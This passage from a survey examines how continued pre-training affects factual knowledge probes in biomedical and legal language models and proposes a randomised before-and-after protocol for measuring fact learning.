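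The probe was meant to test whether a language model could supply the evidence for automatic fact-checking. In the main experiment, a system that used BERT's completions as evidence reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and coverage) of 0.60. A version fine-tuned on passages that the crowdworkers had found on the web reached 0.69.

### Rankings that change with the probe

Someone choosing a biomedical model by its probe scores would pick different models depending on the probe. On BioLAMA's CTD facts, Bio-LM had a higher P@1 than BioBERT with hand-written prompts but a lower one with trained prompts. On MedLAMA, BlueBERT scored higher than BioBERT with three of the four methods and lower with the fourth. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, SciBERT scored well above BlueBERT when the answer wasn't in the question, but on MedLAMA's hard set BlueBERT's P@1 was almost twice SciBERT's.

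Meng and colleagues also ran Contrastive-Probe on BioLAMA. BioBERT's P@1 on the UMLS facts was 0.89%, compared with 5.08% when Sung and colleagues used trained prompts. The 0.89% is lower than plain BERT's 1.44% with trained prompts, so comparing BioBERT's score from one paper with BERT's from the other could easily make further training look harmful.

The results disagree partly because the tests contain different facts. BlueBERT was at its best on the tissue that a disease arises from, and PubMedBERT on the gene that encodes a protein, so a benchmark with more facts of either kind would favour the corresponding model. Some models are also missing from some tests because they lack an output layer for filling gaps. PubMedBERT's published version had none, and among these methods only Contrastive-Probe can test a model without one.

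The ranking of BERT and BioBERT is much more stable. BioBERT scored higher on database facts with every method that tested both: hand-written and trained prompts on BioLAMA, and all four methods on MedLAMA. Because these methods are quite different, a quirk of any one of them is unlikely to explain the gain. But none of these studies included a copy of BERT trained equally long on other text. BioBERT could also score higher without learning new facts, through better default answers, better sorting of names by type or more practice with medical wording.

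Almost no new fill-in-the-mask tests of biomedical masked models seem to have appeared in 2025 and 2026. *BALI* (2025) trains biomedical masked models to match a knowledge graph, but tests them on answering questions, linking names to database entries and extracting relations. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) probes medical facts, but in models that generate text, such as BioGPT and Llama 2. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* deliberately changes the training text and then probes for the effect, but it studies how facts carry over between languages. Nobody appears to have tried this method on a biomedical masked model yet.

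## Legal models tested on masked legal terms

Further training has raised fill-in-the-mask scores far more in law than in biomedicine. On one legal test, where the model has to supply the number of a human-rights article, the score rose from 39.8% to 91.4%. But most of the biomedical tests put database facts into short templates, while the legal ones hide a term in a real paragraph and leave the rest visible. The legal gains could therefore reflect better word prediction, better fact recall or both.

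### The corpus, the models and the eight tasks

Chalkidis, Garneau and colleagues (2023), in *LeXFiles and LegalLAMA*, released a legal corpus, two models trained on it and a benchmark. The corpus, LeXFiles, has 5.8 million documents and about 19 billion tokens of laws, court decisions and contracts from the US, the UK, Canada, India, the EU and the European Court of Human Rights. About 94% of the tokens are American, so the researchers oversampled the smaller collections during training. Human-rights decisions make up 0.4% of the tokens but 2.9% of the training samples.

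The models, called LexLM, start from the weights of RoBERTa base and RoBERTa large. Chalkidis and colleagues trained them for another million steps with 512 passages per step. They also built a new vocabulary of 50,000 tokens from the legal text. Tokens already in RoBERTa's vocabulary kept their vectors, and new ones started with random vectors. The change in vocabulary makes the comparison with RoBERTa harder to interpret than the one between BERT and BioBERT, which share a vocabulary.

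The benchmark, LegalLAMA, has eight tasks made from paragraphs that LexLM did not train on. Each task hides one kind of term, such as a criminal charge or the title of a contract section, and the model ranks only that task's possible answers. If the answer has several tokens, the model fills all the gaps at once. Its score is one divided by the rank of each correct token, averaged over the tokens, so an answer that is wrong as a whole can still get partial credit. For "drug trafficking", a model that ranks "drug" first and "trafficking" fourth scores (1 + 0.25) / 2, or about 0.63.

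Because the lists of answers are short, a model can get a fairly high MRR by luck. If it ranks L answers at random, the correct one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to L, so the expected score is

chance MRR = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L) / L.

With 13 possible answers, the reciprocal ranks sum to 3.18, so chance MRR is 24.5%. With 144 answers, chance MRR is 3.9%. The table gives MRR in percent. The chance figures treat each answer as a single item, so they are only a rough guide for tasks whose answers have several tokens.

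| Hidden term | Possible answers | Chance | RoBERTa base | LexLM base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-rights article numbers | 13 | 24.5 | 39.8 | 91.4 |
| US contract section titles | 20 | 18.0 | 23.6 | 88.2 |
| US contract types | 15 | 22.1 | 43.4 | 84.0 |
| US crime charges | 59 | 7.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| US legal terms | 92 | 5.5 | 47.1 | 66.4 |
| EU legal terms | 42 | 10.3 | 38.0 | 63.1 |
| Human-rights terms | 250 | 2.4 | 45.4 | 81.3 |
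| Canadian criminal code sections | 144 | 3.9 | 15.8 | 50.6 |

Chalkidis and colleagues report averages of 33.1% for RoBERTa and 70.8% for LexLM. These match harmonic means, which give extra weight to the tasks where a model scores lowest. The ordinary averages are 38.7% and 73.5%.

Their table also lists seven possible answers for US legal terms, but seven is the number of topics, and the project's repository gives 92 terms. With seven answers, chance MRR would be 37.0%, which would make RoBERTa's 47.1% unimpressive. Chalkidis and colleagues also cite the seven answers as evidence that the number of possible answers has little effect on difficulty, so this argument should be re-examined.

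The Canadian scores depend heavily on which sections are included. The test has only 321 paragraphs for 144 sections, and most sections appear once. A more detailed table, limited to the 43 sections that appear more than once, gives 45% for RoBERTa and 83% for LexLM. The gain is large whether the scores cover all the sections or only these 43.

### Where the gains are largest

RoBERTa already did fairly well on US crime charges, and LexLM improved on it by less than seven points. One of these probes describes the crime of unlawfully entering a building to commit an offence there, and hides the word "burglary". General English is enough to answer that. But a reader can't work out the number of an article or code section from the meaning of the paragraph. One Canadian probe describes a rule for reviewing bail decisions and hides the section number, 680. The large gains on such tasks are hard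 to explain by a better command of English.

The gains on masked legal terms are much larger than the gains in ordinary word prediction. When Chalkidis and colleagues hid random tokens in human-rights decisions, RoBERTa restored 72.0% of them and LexLM 80.1%. On the article numbers, P@1 rose from 26% to 86%. Chalkidis and colleagues built LegalLAMA partly because random masks often hide easy words like "of".

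Repetition probably helped LexLM, whose further training covered about 256 billion tokens. If the sampling shares apply to tokens, the model made roughly 95 passes over the human-rights decisions and 140 over the Canadian texts, but only about eight over the US court decisions. Each article number also recurs in many decisions, so the same fact appeared in varied wording. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned facts best under similar conditions.

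The score on contract section titles rose by 65 points after about 11 passes over the contracts, but repetition can't explain the whole gain. Contracts reuse the same clauses, and a section that begins by mentioning "any controversy, dispute or claim" is very likely to be titled "Arbitration". Learning this pattern helps a model process contracts, but it mostly teaches the model how lawyers title sections.

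### Is an article number a fact or a way of writing?

In one article-number probe, an applicant complains "under Article ___ of the Convention" that prison authorities failed to protect her son's right to life. The answer is 2, since Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life.

This can reasonably be called a fact, since it can be written as a triple, (Article 2, protects, right to life), and a treaty makes it true. The words "right to life" don't suggest the number 2, so a model can answer reliably only if its training text covered the Convention. Chalkidis and colleagues expect even lawyers from other fields to do no better than chance on this task.

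One reason to call it a convention of wording is that "right to life" is Article 2's title. The court's decisions repeatedly put the title and the number close together, so a model could learn that "2" goes with this phrase, much as it learns that "gear" goes before "shift cable", without learning what the article requires of a prison. Article 35, which sets out when the court can accept a complaint, is an even clearer example because decisions often cite it in stock phrases about complaints being "manifestly ill-founded". RoBERTa's MRR for Article 35 was 13%, and LexLM's was 93%.

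For the prison example, both descriptions seem right. The probe includes the name of the right, and the model must supply the number of the article that protects it. The remaining words don't reveal the number, so a correct answer counts as fact recall, but the fact only links a title to a number. A harder probe would describe a killing by prison guards without mentioning the right to life, so the model would have to connect the events to the article. Chalkidis and colleagues don't report separate scores for paragraphs with and without the title, which would show how much of the 91.4% depends on it.

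Default answers are less of a problem here than in most of the biomedical tests. Chalkidis and colleagues averaged the scores within each article and then across the 13 articles, so a model that ignored the text and always gave the same ranking would score 24.5%, whichever articles it put first. RoBERTa seems to default to small article numbers, since its MRR generally fell as the numbers rose, from 91% on Article 2 to 13% on Article 35. LexLM scored at least 75% on every article.

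Chalkidis and colleagues don't mention removing other copies of the hidden number, so some paragraphs may still contain it. But RoBERTa could also have copied the number from those paragraphs, and it scored only 39.8%, so copying is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

The reverse task, naming an offence from its statute number, can be much harder. One crime probe mentions a new New York statute, "Penal Law article 156", and hides the name of the offence, "computer crime". The surrounding text gives almost no other clue, so the model must have learned what article 156 covers. The best model answered "sexual abuse". This is only one example, but it comes closer to testing pure fact recall than most of the benchmark does.

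### Models trained only on American law

Chalkidis and colleagues also tested three older legal models. LegalBERT was trained on European, British and American texts. CaseLawBERT and PoL-BERT started from random weights and were trained mainly or only on American material. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) describes CaseLawBERT's training as two million steps on US case law alone, with a vocabulary made for law. PoL-BERT is about the size of RoBERTa large, and LegalBERT and CaseLawBERT are close in size to RoBERTa base. The table gives MRR in percent on four of the tasks.

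| Model | Article numbers | Contract section titles | US legal terms | US crime charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | 39.8 | 23.6 | 47.1 | 56.3 |
| RoBERTa large | 41.3 | 44.5 | 54.2 | 62.4 |
| LegalBERT | 91.1 | 80.2 | 60.5 | 51.5 |
| CaseLawBERT | 37.5 | 29.2 | 66.7 | 62.6 |
| PoL-BERT | 35.2 | 64.8 | 44.6 | 43.5 |

Chalkidis and colleagues were surprised that the two American models often did no better than RoBERTa. They suggest that the training texts lacked diversity, but they did not test this. The explanation fits CaseLawBERT less well than the other model, because CaseLawBERT beat RoBERTa base on seven of the eight tasks, though sometimes only narrowly, and beat RoBERTa large on three.

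A simpler explanation for CaseLawBERT's results is that half the tasks concern law outside the US, and two of the others concern contracts. It did well on the terms and charges that appear in American court decisions and poorly on most of the rest. LegalBERT, whose training data included decisions of the human-rights court, scored 54 points higher on article numbers. Both models trained on about 43 billion tokens, so the amount of training can't explain that gap.

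PoL-BERT's results are harder to explain this way, because it did badly even on American terms and charges. It may have had too little training for its size. It processed about 130 billion tokens, compared with two trillion for RoBERTa. Even in US court decisions, it restored only 63.8% of randomly hidden tokens, while RoBERTa large restored 72.5%.

CaseLawBERT was also worse than RoBERTa base at predicting randomly masked tokens in US decisions (64.4% against 68.2%), but almost 20 points better at predicting masked US legal terms. The token scores aren't strictly comparable because the models split words differently. Even so, performance on random tokens was evidently a poor guide to performance on legal terms.

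#### A newer test with American court decisions

Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, provide a better comparison. They further trained ModernBERT, a recent BERT-style model, on 8.3 million US court decisions (about 13 billion words). They also trained models with the same design from scratch on the same decisions, using a legal vocabulary. The table gives the models' MRR on LegalLAMA in percent.

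| Hidden term | Base, original | Base, further trained | Base, from scratch | Large, original | Large, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US legal terms | 48 | 60 | 65 | 62 | 70 |
| US crime charges | 50 | 57 | 59 | 63 | 66 |
| US contract section titles | 23 | 44 | 71 | 32 | 55 |
| Human-rights article numbers | 38 | 39 | 39 | 45 | 40 |
| Human-rights terms | 45 | 44 | 41 | 58 | 54 |
| EU legal terms | 41 | 40 | 36 | 50 | 45 |

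Further training improved results on American terms but left results on European terms unchanged or slightly worse. Stammbach and Henderson attribute the losses to the difference between US decisions and European texts. The European tasks are a partial control, because scores on them should also have risen if the model had only become better at reading legal English or handling the test format. The improvement must therefore come from something more specific to American law, although that could be its phrases as much as its facts.

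Together with the earlier results, this also makes the rise in LexLM's score on article numbers more convincing. RoBERTa, ModernBERT, CaseLawBERT and the further-trained ModernBERT all scored about 40%, even though two of them were trained on a very large amount of legal text. LegalBERT and LexLM, which were trained on the human-rights court's decisions, scored above 90%.

The from-scratch results count against the diversity hypothesis. At the base size, the model trained only on US decisions averaged 48% over the eight tasks, compared with 37% for the original ModernBERT and 43% for the further-trained version. Training on a narrow collection therefore doesn't necessarily lead to low scores. But at the large size, the from-scratch model averaged 47% and the original 48%, so narrow training isn't reliably better either.

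Scores on contract section titles rose sharply, even though the training text contained no separate collection of contracts. The models may have learned the clauses from contracts quoted in court decisions. They may also have become better at filling in headings.

Other recent legal encoders seem to have had no comparable test. In *Domain adaptation of Russian ModernBERT for long legal documents*, Litvak, Gvozdetsky and colleagues (2026) further trained a Russian model on legislation and measured its loss on 1,031 segments of court decisions. With the same tokens hidden for both models, the loss fell by 0.07 to 0.11. They warn that this does not show the model is useful for practical legal work, and they did not probe for facts. *Mecellem Models* (2026) evaluates Turkish legal encoders by how well they restore hidden words and retrieve documents. The checkpoints that were best at retrieval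 came before the training loss reached its minimum.

### LexT5 and the number of masks

LegalLAMA gives BERT-style models one mask for each token of the answer. In *LexSumm and LexT5*, Santosh, Weiss and Grabmair (2024) object that this reveals the answer's length. They used T5 instead, which needs only one marker for a gap of any length. They further trained T5-base on LeXFiles to produce LexT5, then ranked every possible answer by its average log probability per token under each model. The table gives MRR in percent.

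| Hidden term | T5 | LexT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-rights article numbers | 45 | 93 |
| US contract section titles | 64 | 71 |
| US contract types | 38 | 68 |
| US crime charges | 49 | 56 |
| US legal terms | 53 | 74 |
| EU legal terms | 55 | 83 |
| Human-rights terms | 55 | 88 |
| Canadian criminal code sections | 33 | 70 |

The objection is sound, but the length clue can't be the main reason for LexLM's gains. In both experiments, scores rose by about 50 points on article numbers and by seven on crime charges, even though LexT5 had no such clue. The clue also couldn't help with article numbers, since every answer is a single token.

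Santosh and colleagues also use the clue to explain why Chalkidis and colleagues found longer answers harder, while LexT5's improvements showed no relation to answer length. This explanation is less convincing, because knowing that an answer has four tokens rules out all the shorter ones, which should make long answers easier. The two findings also concern slightly different things, scores in the first and improvements in the second.

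The results on contract section titles show how much a gain can depend on the starting model and the scoring. RoBERTa rose from 23.6% to 88.2% after further training, but T5 began at 64% and rose only to 71%. T5's original web training data may have included more contracts, or ranking whole titles may be easier than filling separate gaps. In either case, RoBERTa's rise of 65 points is a poor estimate of how much models learn about contracts from LeXFiles.

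### Legal facts in text-generating models

Questions about particular cases and laws are closer to a database probe, because they name only a subject and a relation. In *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024) tested several text-generating models on 8,920 of these questions, such as who wrote the majority opinion in "Lau v. Nichols". The models included Mistral-7B and SaulLM, which is Mistral-7B with further training on legal documents.

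El Hamdani and colleagues ran every model with and without five solved examples in the prompt. The table covers the runs with examples. In half of those, the prompt also included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when unsure. Precision is the share of answered questions that the model got right, and recall is the share of all questions that it got right. All figures are percentages.

| Prompt | Model | Precision | Recall | Declined to answer |
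|---|---|---|---|---|
| May decline | Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 59.4 | 5.8 |
| May decline | SaulLM | 81.2 | 48.9 | 39.8 |
| No such instruction | Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 59.5 | 0.8 |
| No such instruction | SaulLM | 62.9 | 62.9 | 0.0 |

El Hamdani and colleagues emphasise the rise in precision from 63% to 81% and conclude that legal training substantially improves factual accuracy. But SaulLM gave about 940 fewer correct answers than Mistral in that setting. It was more precise because it declined many questions that it would have got wrong. Declining those questions is valuable to a lawyer, but it isn't evidence that SaulLM stored new facts. Without the instruction, SaulLM's recall was only 3.4 points higher. The legal text may not be why SaulLM declined more questions either, because the tested versions of both models had also been trained to follow instructions, and that training may have differed.

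Even the small gain depends on how answers are marked. The table counts an answer as correct if it contains the right name anywhere. When El Hamdani and colleagues required the answer to consist only of the name or a listed alias, recall without the instruction was 4.9% for Mistral and 57.6% for SaulLM. Under that rule alone, legal training would appear to add about 53 points, but Mistral had mostly given the right names inside longer answers.

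The gain of about three points is far smaller than LexLM's gain on article numbers. The models and tests are too different to compare directly, but repetition could explain part of the difference. The human-rights court cites the same few articles throughout its decisions, whereas a legal collection may name the author of a particular opinion only once or twice.

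## Designing a before-and-after test of fact learning

Further training can raise a model's score on fact probes even if the training text never states the facts. To see how much the stated facts contribute, a tester can remove some of them from the text, train the model and check whether it still improves on them. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* describes retraining on altered text as the classic way to show causation. Removing facts this way requires a list of the facts the text states, which the car-complaint experiment didn't have.

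### The protocol

1. List facts that the corpus states, such as (amantadine, treats, influenza), and probe the original model for each one in several wordings. Keep the facts that it never or rarely gets right.
2. Pair up facts that share a relation and an answer and that the corpus states about equally often. Toss a coin for each pair to put one fact in set A and the other in set B.
3. Remove the passages that state B's facts from the corpus, and leave A's in.
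4. Shuffle the remaining text and train the model on it.
5. Probe both sets before and after training, in wordings that appear neither in step 1 nor in the training text.
6. Go back to the original model and repeat the training with A's statements removed and B's left in.

The effect of stating the facts is then

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) used it on the Pythia family of language models to measure how much training on a passage improves a model's predictions of that passage. The calculation is valid if the two sets would have changed equally, on average, had the training text contained neither. The coin toss ensures this, apart from chance differences between the sets.

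Matching the answers makes those chance differences smaller. Suppose "influenza" is the answer to 100 probes in A and only 20 in B. A model that began to answer "influenza" for every drug would improve more on A. If each answer appears equally often in both sets, this change would improve both scores equally.

The new wordings in step 5 keep memory for particular sentences from counting as recall of the facts. The swap in step 6 lets the tester compare each fact's score when the training text states it with its score when the text omits it. A fact that happens to be easy then helps A in one run and B in the other. The swap doubles the compute needed, but continual pre-training takes little compute compared with training from scratch.

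### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs the protocol with 1,000 facts in each set and gets these (invented) results:

| Set | Correct before | Gained | Lost | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, statements kept | 80 (8%) | 200 | 20 | 260 (26%) | +18 points |
| B, statements removed | 80 (8%) | 140 | 30 | 190 (19%) | +11 points |

The model gained 18 points on facts that its training text stated and 11 points on set B, whose facts the text did not state. The effect of stating the facts is therefore 7 points. A plain before-and-after test has no set B, so all 18 points would have looked like fact learning.

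To see how precise the 7 points are, count each fact as +1 if the model gained it, −1 if the model lost it and 0 otherwise. For a set of n facts, the variance of these numbers is

(gained + lost) / n − (average change)².

The variance is 0.22 − 0.18² = 0.188 for A and 0.17 − 0.11² = 0.158 for B. The standard error of the difference is √(0.188/1,000 + 0.158/1,000) = 0.019, or about 1.9 points. The 95% interval is the 7-point difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 3.4 to 10.6 points. The effect is very unlikely to be zero, but its size is uncertain. With 100 facts per set, the standard error would be 5.9 points, and the same difference could easily arise by chance.

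Even 1.9 points is probably too low, because the formula treats the facts as independent. If training makes "influenza" a more likely answer, it affects every probe with that answer. Resampling whole relations, or whole groups of facts with the same answer, gives a fairer interval than resampling single facts.

### Why failed probes improve anyway

Testing only facts that the model initially gets wrong leaves room for learning, but it also produces a false gain because the score on those facts can't fall. Suppose a model loses 24% of its correct answers and gains new ones equal to 22% of the original number, as BERT did in *BERTnesia*. If it starts with 300 correct answers out of 1,000, it loses 72 and gains 66, so its overall score falls from 30% to 29.4%. On the 700 facts it initially got wrong, however, its score rises from 0% to 9.4%.

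This is an example of regression to the mean. Items chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again. In some of the failed probes, the right answer was in second place, and almost any further training will move a few of those answers into first.

Because the tester selects the facts before tossing the coin, the false gain affects A and B equally, and the subtraction removes it. Measuring the "before" score with new wordings also helps. In the worked example, both sets start at 8% rather than zero because the original model gets some of the facts right when the question is reworded. Further training can make the model lose those 80 facts as well as gain others.

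### What the results would mean

| Set A | Set B | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays level | The model learned stated facts, and little else that helps on the probes |
| Rises | Rises less | It learned some stated facts and also got used to the field |
| Rises | Rises equally | It got used to the field, or the text still contained B's facts |
| Stays level | Falls | Training did general damage, and reading the facts made up for it |
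| Falls | Falls equally | Training did damage, with no sign of fact learning |
| Stays level | Stays level | The model learned nothing relevant, or the probes can't bring it out |

In the fourth row, a tester who looked only at A would conclude that the model had learned nothing, even though the statements had kept its score from falling.

"Equally" has to mean that the interval around the difference is narrow and close to zero. A difference of 1 point with an interval from −10 to 12 is compatible with most of the outcomes in the table. It also helps to run a few probes that reuse the wording of the training text. If A scores higher than B on those but not on the new wordings, the model has memorised sentences but can't recall the facts in any other form.

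### Removing the facts in set B

Deleting the sentences that state a fact may not be enough. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* describes an experiment with an English next-word model of 572 million parameters, further trained on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. The researchers removed 500 facts from the Persian text in several ways, then tested each model in Persian by having it choose among the right answer and four similar wrong ones.

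| Persian training text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0 |
| Everything | 46.6 |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0 |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4 |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced by neutral ones | 28.0 |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2 |

Removing the sentences with both names lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, less than half of the 14.2-point drop from removing every mention of the subject. The researchers suspect that the model pieced facts together across sentences, as it could if one sentence named a drug and the next began "It treats influenza". Alternatively, models may do better on names they have seen. The neutral sentences are evidence against this, since they kept the names and didn't help, although repeating near-identical sentences may itself have lowered accuracy.

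For the A/B comparison, a reasonable compromise is to remove whole passages that contain both a B subject and its answer, under any of their names. If every mention of B's subjects were removed, the training text would include A's names but not B's. The search should cover brand names ("Symmetrel" for amantadine) and reversed statements such as "influenza responds to amantadine". A second search for passages that share long runs of words with the removed ones will find lightly edited copies.

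Facts that share a passage have to go into the same set, because removing the passage for one would also remove the other. For example, one sentence might list two diseases that amantadine treats.

Searching for pairs of names also turns up passages that don't state the fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to find web documents that contain both the main name in a quiz question and its answer. They read one such document for each of 300 questions. Only 33% of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. For set B, false matches only waste some text. For set A, they mean that the text may not state some of the facts. If it states only 60% of them, an average effect of 7 points corresponds to nearly 12 points on the facts it does state. It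 is therefore worth reading a sample of the passages for both sets.

Kandpal and colleagues then deleted the matching documents for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many matching documents, but little on those that had few, which the original model mostly got wrong anyway. This is a good reason to match A and B by how often the text states each fact, and to report the effect separately for rare and common facts.

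But the deletions removed about 30% of the text, so the retrained model also had 30% fewer training steps. Kandpal and colleagues looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, so their result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the shorter training. A comparison group of questions whose documents stayed in the text would have shown that. In the A/B design, the same model answers both sets of questions, so a shortage of text affects them equally.

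Even after a perfect removal, B may still be able to infer some of the removed facts from others. When Kassner and colleagues trained BERT from scratch on invented triples, it correctly completed 98% of unseen facts that followed from the same fact stated with a synonymous relation, and 81% of those that followed from a general rule, such as that mammals have hair. It completed almost none that required combining two facts. Such inferences will raise B's score as well as A's, so the 7 points in the worked example measure only what the model gained from having the facts stated. That may be less than all it learned about them from the text.

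### Invented facts

If the facts are invented, the tester doesn't have to find and remove existing statements from the corpus. The tester makes up drug names whose endings don't hint at their use and assigns each drug a disease at random. For one set of drugs, the tester adds statements of these facts to the corpus in varied wording, repeating some facts 5 times and others 50. The corpus mentions a second set of drugs equally often but never says what they treat. The original model can't know any of the answers, and the tester knows exactly how often the model has read each fact.

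The drawback of invented facts is that they test the training method, not the corpus. They can show that a model stores facts that appear 50 times in its training text, but not which of the field's real facts it has stored. Real facts may also be easier to learn if they fit a pattern the model has already learned. A tester with enough time could add a few hundred invented facts to the same training run as the real ones.

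In *FictionalQA*, the closest published example, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write news articles, blog posts and other documents about them. They trained several next-word models on the documents for two-thirds of the events, mixed with 19 times as much ordinary web text. The table shows how one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, did on four-option questions about the events included in training and the events left out.

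| Questions about | Number | Before | After | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training text | 1,984 | 31.9% | 45.3% | 357 | 91 |
| Events left out | 1,052 | 30.5% | 43.4% | 183 | 47 |

In a plain before-and-after test, the model would have appeared to learn the answers to 13% of the questions. But it also improved by 12.9 points on questions about events it had never read about, only 0.5 points less than on events it had read about. By the formula from the worked example, this difference has a standard error of 1.7 points and an interval from about −2.9 to 3.9, so the effect of reading about an event could be zero. Training on web text alone brought no such improvement, so the gain came from the fictional documents, but apparently from something that documents about different events have in common. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models seem to learn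 mainly "distributionally, not atomically".

The result is weaker evidence against fact learning than it looks, because many questions had poor answer options. Nearly a third of the questions offered "Western and Eastern", which the original model often ranked first whatever the question. Of the 357 answers that the model gained on trained events, 93 came from questions where it switched away from that option, as did 54 of the 183 gained on the other events. Better options might have left a clearer difference between the two groups. The type of training text also mattered, as structured lists of the invented facts helped the models less than varied documents did, even though the models memorised the lists almost perfectly.

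### Several runs and a check on general facts

The order of the text and the choice of masks are random, so the result of a single run may be due to chance. The tester should repeat the experiment with different random seeds and, ideally, a new coin toss each time. Effects of 6, 7 and 8 points in three repetitions are much stronger evidence than effects of −3, 7 and 17, although the average is the same. Lesci and colleagues point out that averaging over runs also changes what is measured, from what one particular model learned to what models trained in this way usually learn.

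They also found that a passage's position in the training text and the learning rate at that point affected how strongly the Pythia models memorised it. Shuffling prevents A's facts from clustering at a favourable point in the run.

Testing the model on a set of general facts, such as LAMA or BEAR, shows what it has forgotten. Software such as LM-Pub-Quiz can run this test at intervals during training. The test needs its own comparison, because a model may forget general facts whatever it trains on. In the experiment with fictional events, Llama's loss on the answers to real trivia questions rose during training. It rose in much the same way when the researchers left the fiction out, so the invented facts were probably not the cause.

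### Studies that come close

Nobody appears to have run this whole protocol on a masked model, but two studies contain important parts of it.

#### Facts present in and absent from the training text

Li, Li and colleagues, who measured which words a masked model relies on to restore a fact, also tried a new way of choosing masks. In *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022), they hid the object of a fact only if Wikidata listed a single possible answer. In a sentence about who directed the film *War Horse*, they would hide "Steven Spielberg" but not the film's title, since Spielberg has directed many films. They used this method, which they call deterministic masking, to further train RoBERTa-base and BART-base on Wikipedia. BART reads damaged text and writes out the repaired version.

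They then split ParaRel's facts by whether the further training text covered them. Before this training, RoBERTa got 43.0% of the covered facts right and 33.1% of the absent ones. The table shows how many points it gained.

| Tokens hidden | Gain on absent facts | Gain on covered facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Random whole words | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Subjects and objects | 4.4 | 4.8 |
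| Objects with one possible answer | 5.5 | 6.2 |

If the absent facts serve as set B, stating a fact in the training text adds only 0.4 to 2.0 points, depending on the masks. With deterministic masking, the gain on facts that the text didn't cover was almost 90% as large as the gain on facts it did cover. Li and colleagues attribute part of the improvement from random masking to Wikipedia's formal style, which makes the model more likely to produce factual words.

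The paper calls deterministic masking's gain on absent facts surprising and puts it at 3–4%. Accuracy on these facts was 5.5 points higher than the original RoBERTa's. The 3–4% figure fits a comparison with the other masking methods, on a score that combines accuracy with consistency across wordings. The paper also says the other methods "get stuck" on absent facts, although all three improved RoBERTa's accuracy on them.

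Further training most likely produced these gains by making it easier for RoBERTa to recall facts it had already learned. Its original training data included Wikipedia, so "absent" here means absent only from the further training data. Better default answers could also have contributed.

The comparison is weaker than one that randomly assigned which facts the text covered, because the covered facts were easier from the start, by almost 10 points, and probably better known. Scores on easier and harder facts might improve by different amounts even if the text stated neither. The software that matched facts to paragraphs would also have missed some statements, so the text may contain some of the facts that Li and colleagues counted as absent. The largest difference between the two gains, 4.0 points, came from a version of RoBERTa trained for four times as long, on a larger part of Wikipedia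 and with two additional training tasks. This is what one would expect if more exposure led to more fact learning, but the larger text may state some of the facts counted as absent.

#### Tests built from the training text

AdaXEval, a method for building tests, solves the problem of identifying which facts a corpus states. Zhao, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025) created it for *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation*, a study of llm-jp-3-13B, an English and Japanese next-word model with 13 billion parameters. They trained the model further on biomedical abstracts in either English or Japanese, making four passes through half a billion tokens.

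The researchers built the test from sentences in the training abstracts that name at least two biomedical entities. Three language models judged whether each sentence states a fact and extracted the triple. GPT-4.1 then wrote a fill-in-the-blank sentence close to the original, a reworded question and three wrong answers. For example, "Blood sugar level can be controlled by ___" becomes "Which substance helps manage glycemic levels in the body?" After filtering, about 82,000 English sentences yielded 3,236 test items, and about 72,000 Japanese sentences yielded 2,553.

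The gap sentences measure memorising, and the reworded questions measure what Zhao and colleagues call generalising. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training. The last column shows the gain when they asked about the facts in the language the model had not trained on.

| Training text | Close to the original | Reworded | Other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.1 → 59.6 | 32.6 → 54.7 | +3.6 points |
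| Japanese | 45.7 → 75.9 | 34.9 → 53.8 | +3.1 points |

In English, the model gained 23.5 points on the original wording and 22.1 on the reworded questions. In Japanese, it gained 30.2 points on the original wording and 18.9 on the reworded questions. A test that used only sentences close to the training text would therefore have made the Japanese training look more successful than the English, even though the Japanese gain on the reworded questions was smaller.

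Zhao and colleagues found that later in training, the loss on the correct gap sentences began to rise, but accuracy kept improving for a while because the loss on the wrong answers rose faster. This is a reason to score A and B by how the model ranks the candidates, not by the probability of the right answer alone.

The main results have no set B, so they can't show how much of the 22-point English gain came from reading those particular facts. A model that has read half a billion tokens of biomedical text will be better at ruling out implausible answers, and some of the wrong options were fairly easy to rule out. When the first author rated a sample of the items, the wrong English answers scored 2.16 out of 3 for plausibility, the lowest mark on any of the three-point scales. The small gains in Japanese don't settle the question either, since familiarity with English medical wording would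 help little there.

The missing control would be simple to add because AdaXEval already records which document each fact came from. Before training, a tester could choose half of the facts at random and remove their source documents, along with any others that state them. The tester could then ask the same reworded questions about both halves.

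## Whether better probe scores help in other tasks

LexLM predicted masked legal terms much better than RoBERTa, but it scored only slightly higher on legal classification tasks after Chalkidis and colleagues fine-tuned both models on them. At the base size, LexLM averaged 59.0 and RoBERTa 58.4. A model can evidently get much better at filling in a field's terms with little improvement on the field's tasks.

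### What fine-tuning discards

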